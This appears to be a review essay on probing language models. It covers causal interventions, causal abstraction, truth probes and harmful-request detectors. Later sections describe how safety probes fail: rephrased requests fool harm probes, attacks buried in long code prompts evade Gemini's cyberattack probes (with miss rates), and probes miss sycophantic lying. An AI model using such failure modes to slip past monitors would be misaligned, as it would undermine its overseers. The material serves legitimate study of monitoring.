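$$\mathbf{r}'=\mathbf{r}-\frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert^{2}}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}$$

This subtracts the part of **r** that lies along **θ**, after which a probe with those weights gives every word the same answer. They repeated this until no linear probe could detect grammatical number, let BERT finish processing the sentence, and measured how many percentage points its accuracy in choosing the verb had dropped.

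| Layer where they deleted number | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost, deleting at the subject | 32 | 29 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points lost, deleting at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most one point in any of these layers. So BERT uses the number information that the probe found, at the subject in the early layers and at the verb in the late ones. In the layers between, it passes the information from the subject to the verb.

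At the subject, BERT's last four layers resemble the toy model. A probe can still read the noun's number there almost perfectly, but BERT no longer uses it, so deleting it has no effect. Deleting the number at the verb in layers 7 and 8 also has no effect, but this needs a different explanation. The number is already readable there and BERT needs it at the verb in later layers, but it can probably recover the deleted information from the rest of the sentence. A deletion that has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the model has no use for the information.

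Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT stores grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs. Deleting the directions learned from nouns did not hurt performance at the verb, and deleting those learned from verbs did not hurt it at the noun. Yet a single probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read the number of both. Someone who saw only that probe's score might have concluded that BERT has one general representation of number.

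Finally, they blocked attention, the mechanism through which one word's representation takes in information from others. The score fell by only about 10 points when the verb couldn't attend to the subject, but by up to 40 when no word could. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

### Interventions can inherit the confound

Deleting a property tests whether the model uses it only if the deletion changes nothing else. Suppose most of the feminine subjects in the toy model's sentences are plural. After we delete *a*, a probe can still predict gender better than chance from *b*, so the method of Elazar and colleagues deletes *b* as well. The model can then no longer produce the right verb, and we wrongly conclude that it was using gender.

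Elazar and colleagues warned that deleting one property can also remove others correlated with it, and they included a check for this. After deleting a property, they gave the model the correct labels for it and retrained the output layer. If this did not restore the model's accuracy, the deletion must have removed something else too. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that other information was lost. But the check is less sensitive when properties are strongly correlated. If gender predicted number almost perfectly, giving back the gender labels would repair nearly all the damage, even if deleting gender had also removed number.

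Hall Maudslay's objection also applies to causal methods. If a probe for syntax relies partly on meaning, as the Jabberwocky results suggest, then deleting what it found deletes some meaning too. A drop in performance would show only that the model uses one or the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a related trade-off, in which a more powerful intervention may remove a property more completely but also do more "collateral damage" to the rest of the representation.

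*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures both sides of this trade-off. An intervention is complete if it fully removes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone, and the paper uses separate "validation probes" to check each. Methods that change a property to a different value were more reliable than methods that remove it, which is a reason for caution about the deletion experiments above. The most reliable interventions also had the largest and most consistent effects on the models' performance. This evidence is useful, but it still depends on probes. If the validation probe for syntax also responds to meaning, the test cannot show whether an intervention changed one without changing the other.

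### How complex a map from network to algorithm may be

Causal abstraction, a more ambitious framework, tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a step in the algorithm, such as checking whether two items are equal, and identify the part of the network's representation that they think holds the result. They run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. The percentage of trials in which it does is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

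The step's result may be spread over many of the representation's numbers, so researchers first transform the representation with a reversible function called an alignment map. They make the swap in the transformed version, then reverse the transformation. They usually train the map to make the swaps succeed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be as complex as we like. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five assumptions:

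1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs have different representations in every layer.
3. In every layer, there is some representation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a representation identifies its input, it contains everything needed to calculate what the algorithm would do, and some representation will make the network give that answer. A complex enough map can therefore do the calculation itself and produce that representation. Pimentel and colleagues had relied on the second assumption in their 2020 proof about BERT.

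The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also included some that could not. In one task with two possible answers, the most complex map reached over 80% intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. In another, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The researchers matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, though the two smallest never learned the task even after full training.

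As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. For the largest model, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own progress on the task. This suggests that training puts the information into a simpler form, but Sutter and colleagues said they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. They also found that a map trained with one set of names failed on sentences with new ones, so testing maps on unfamiliar data may expose some of the matches that don't show how the model works.

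This repeats the 2020 dispute over probe complexity, as the paper acknowledges ("we revive this debate"). A powerful map may carry out the algorithm instead of finding it, just as a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Pimentel is the only author who had also worked on Hall Maudslay's papers. The paper cites the one on information theory, but neither of the two that Hall Maudslay led.

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, because at the time nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in a non-linear form. But in *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues, again including Pimentel, found that linear maps can also connect unrelated parts of a model in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

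The toy model, which resembles a thought experiment in their paper, shows how this happens. Two sentences both have *b* = −0.4, but one has a masculine subject (*a* = −1) and the other a feminine subject (*a* = +1). The model outputs "is" for both. A researcher might treat the diagonal direction halfway between *a* and *b* as a single variable and copy its value from the feminine sentence into the masculine one. This adds 1 to both numbers, so the masculine sentence moves from (−1, −0.4) to (0, 0.6). Because *b* is now positive, the model outputs "are", and gender appears to control the verb. The model's ordinary output reveals the error here, because the feminine sentence still gets "is". It would not reveal the error if every feminine subject in the test sentences were plural.

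### What correlations can still predict

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defends causal methods by arguing that evidence should match the claim. Researchers often describe correlations in causal language, but only an intervention can show what changing a representation would do. The paper accepts that several explanations may still fit the results of an intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes using probes only to suggest hypotheses for causal tests, though it allows that a correlation may be good enough if it also holds in the data where people will rely on it.

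The best case for correlational evidence builds on that exception. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One required only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also required them to be properly nested. The string "())(" satisfies the first rule but not the second, and the models had seen nothing like it in training.

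The researchers examined attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, using only familiar kinds of strings. Some heads tracked where a string broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually applied that rule to new strings. But disabling the heads showed that some had made models less likely to follow the nesting rule, so the heads predicted a model's behavior even where they did not cause it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, disabling the relevant heads did not change how the models handled new sentences, though the heads still predicted it. The causal tests were also limited, because the effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was only weakly related to the effect on new ones.

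Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers learned from correlations that people with red hair respond differently to painkillers. A reliable sign is enough to predict what a model will do, even if it isn't part of the mechanism. However, Li and colleagues established their correlation across hundreds of models whose behaviour they could check. Using a probe score from a single model to predict its behaviour would first require a similar comparison across many models.

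## What the objections mean for probing large language models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models with higher scores on syntax probes also handle grammar better. The study covered 32 openly available models, from relatives of BERT to Llama 3.1, with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Christopher Manning, who had co-designed the structural probe, was a co-author.

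### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability.

They then ran three probes on the grammatical sentences: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the representations, and a "head word" probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's input vector from its representation. This guards against part of the problem that the Jabberwocky experiment exposed, but the paper cites none of Hall Maudslay's work, so this is agreement rather than documented influence.

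| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Rotated and rescaled variant | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Head word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |

The slope is the change in BLiMP accuracy, in points, associated with one extra point of probe score. Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for, and it can fall below zero when the score accounts for nothing. The structural probe accounts for about 5%, and chance alone would produce a slope at least this large about 12% of the time. A sample of 32 models could miss a modest relationship, so the result doesn't rule one out. But the fit is too weak to predict from a probe score how well a model handles grammar.

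Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP showed a significant relationship with any of these probes: the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrusted even this result because the scores of a fourth probe, added as a control, predicted how well the models handled irregular word forms. The control probe learns how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in a standard set of word vectors, which has nothing to do with trees.

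They also examined four especially hard sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions and similar constructions. For each set they identified a link, such as the one between subject and verb, that a model plausibly needs to choose correctly. In three of the four sets, the probe's success in finding this link matched the model's success on the pair for only about 40–60% of pairs in most models.

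If the probe were right half the time and its successes were unrelated to the model's, we would expect a match rate of 50%. However, a low rate can also arise because one task is harder than the other. Suppose the model chooses correctly in 90% of pairs and the probe finds the link in 30%. Even if the model were right every time the probe was, the two would match in only 40% of pairs (30% where both are right and 10% where both are wrong).

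The study covers only English, and because it is observational, it can't show whether the models use the trees that probes find. Many of the models scored well on BLiMP, so the weak fit is a problem with using probes to measure grammatical ability, not a sign that the models lack it.

### Nearby words and deep structures

Some of the mismatches may come from a bias in the probes themselves. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe, an extension that also predicts the direction and label of each link. It cites two papers Hall Maudslay co-wrote, the Jabberwocky paper and the information-theory paper, as evidence that probe scores can mislead.

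They trained the probes on ordinary English, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They generated 80,000 test sentences, most of them in three controlled benchmarks. One uses prepositional phrases ("The mouse by the cat moves"), another puts one clause inside another ("The cat that the fox chases moves"), and the third adds clauses at the end ("The cat believes that the mouse moves"). Each has one to three levels of nesting. They also generated simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, which add distance without adding another noun.

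The probes tended to link words that were close together. In the simple sentences, a distance of just three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences with a single prepositional phrase, the Polar Probe produced more wrong analyses than right ones, often linking the verb to the noun next to it as well as to the subject. It made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both were plural.

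An average score can hide a probe's failure to identify a verb's subject. "The mouse by the cat moves" has five links. A probe that links "moves" to "cat" instead of "mouse" gets the subject wrong, but if it gets the other four links right, its UUAS is still 80%. Maudslay and Cotterell warned in 2021 that many easy links can obscure mistakes on a few hard ones, and that the hard ones may be more revealing.

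Accuracy also fell for words deep in the tree. At a depth of ten links in ordinary text, the probes did about as well as distances calculated from the raw representations without training. But the distance between words in the sentence mattered more than their depth. When clauses were nested, the probes did better on the innermost subject and verb, which are deepest in the tree but next to each other, than on the outer ones.

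Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards such links. The models may also store syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or not encode it fully. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that probes should cope better with nonsense than with long or deep links. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an unexpected word in real text still has a meaning that can help a probe guess the word's role.

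Despite these problems, the probes found links far more accurately than either the raw representations or a baseline that joins nearby words. Probing newer models therefore still calls for caution, but probes do recover some real structure from them. Neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so neither shows whether this holds for the much larger models now in use.

### Truth and harm in different words

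Many recent probes target properties other than syntax, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. These probes can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this by reversing the Jabberwocky design, removing the property and keeping the wording that usually goes with it. Their probes separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with at least 98.6% accuracy. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless words, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that counts words and short phrases, without a language model, also scored above 95% on most of the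 original data.

Odd wording may explain some of the fall in the probes' performance. "Make a bread" isn't natural English, and rephrasing probably made the requests more natural as well as changing their pattern. But when asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of ordinary and harmful prompts correctly. They could evidently tell the two apart, so the probes' failure is weak evidence about what information the models contain.

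Other researchers kept the property fixed and changed the wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos, rearranged the word order or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered set, so no probe was tested on a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was at least 0.96 on the simplest set of statements in their original form, and it fell as the altered text became less predictable to the model. AUC fell very little in one Gemma model and steeply in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

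Haller and colleagues concluded that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. But typos and machine translation may also have garbled some of the facts, which would make the statements harder for any reader to judge. A change of wording can lower a probe's performance even more if the probe isn't retrained. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty" probe that was almost perfect on the kind of question it was trained on had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

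Probes did better when the topic changed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one kind of truth at a time, such as empirical facts, logic or facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe also worked well on the other kinds. But the probes almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user (AUC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on everything, including sycophantic lying. A probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of truth, because training on narrow examples may have led the probe to use a different representation.

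### What the text alone gives away

The Majority baseline in the Jabberwocky paper showed how much of a tree a probe could guess without any representations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied the same reasoning to published probes of large language models. Garg calculated a "floor", the score that a classifier achieves from simple features of the input text, and asked how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

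$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Garg cites Pimentel and colleagues for the principle behind it. Garg set the ceiling to 1 for the published language-model probes.

One truth probe, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, passed this test easily. The text-only classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.97, so *U* is 0.48/0.51, or 0.94. By contrast, probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but the text-only classifier already scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations in that study were role-played to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them internally.

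This is also why the dependence of some truth probes on wording doesn't justify dismissing them all. When Garg trained and tested the text-only classifier on the same set of number comparisons, it scored at least 0.97. So the same kind of probe can provide strong evidence on one test and almost none on another.

### Detectors that do not isolate their property

The Jabberwocky paper itself offers a good reply to much of this criticism. Maudslay and Cotterell aimed their objection at scientific claims, not at engineering. A practical parser may use meaning, and a detector of harmful requests may likewise rely on phrasing, as long as it catches those requests.

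*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) shows how a probe can be useful to an engineer without telling a scientist which direction is the model's representation of harm. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models and on three benchmarks not used in training, and 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough. But the direction the probe used depended on how the researchers extracted the representations. Taking them from the last position of a chat-formatted prompt gave a direction almost at right angles to the one from taking maximum values across the prompt, and removing the first direction left the second essentially intact.

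The engineering defence fails when the relationship between the cue and the property changes after the probe is deployed. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a probe flags every prompt with a certain style of phrasing. In the test data, all the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones have this phrasing. The probe then raises 99 false alarms, and about half of its warnings are correct. If 5% of harmless prompts have this phrasing after deployment, the probe raises 495 false alarms and about 17% of its warnings are correct, although neither the probe nor the language model has changed.

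*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides evidence of this problem. Its probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would depend on how common such prompts are, so these figures don't measure it. The threshold for raising an alarm also failed to carry over from one dataset to another. AUC would not reveal this, because it measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

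Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks shows both the value and the weakness of the engineering approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed. But probes that worked on short prompts often failed when the same kind of request appeared in a prompt filled with code, up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words) long.

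| Probe | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Ordinary long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| The same, but using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The first probe averages its score over the whole prompt. This average is a good sign of harm when the prompt is short, because most of the text is the request, but in a long prompt the code outweighs the request. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still needed training on long prompts.

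The table also shows why researchers still need to justify their choice of metric, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues argued about UUAS and DSpr. The second probe is perfect and the third is terrible on false alarms for long prompts, but the third does better than the second on missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the error rates, giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks because real attacks are rare. This weighting follows from the detector's purpose, and a scientist studying what a model represents would have no reason to use it.

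They found two ways to repair the probe. Training on long prompts worked but cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe that scores short stretches of text separately missed only 3.03% of long attacks after training on short prompts alone. Both repairs required them to know that long prompts would be a problem, but not to establish that the probe isolates harm. When engineers can't anticipate how the input will change, they have a practical reason to care whether a probe detects the property itself. Maudslay and Cotterell similarly asked whether language models' representations need a notion of syntax to generalise properly, but left the question open.
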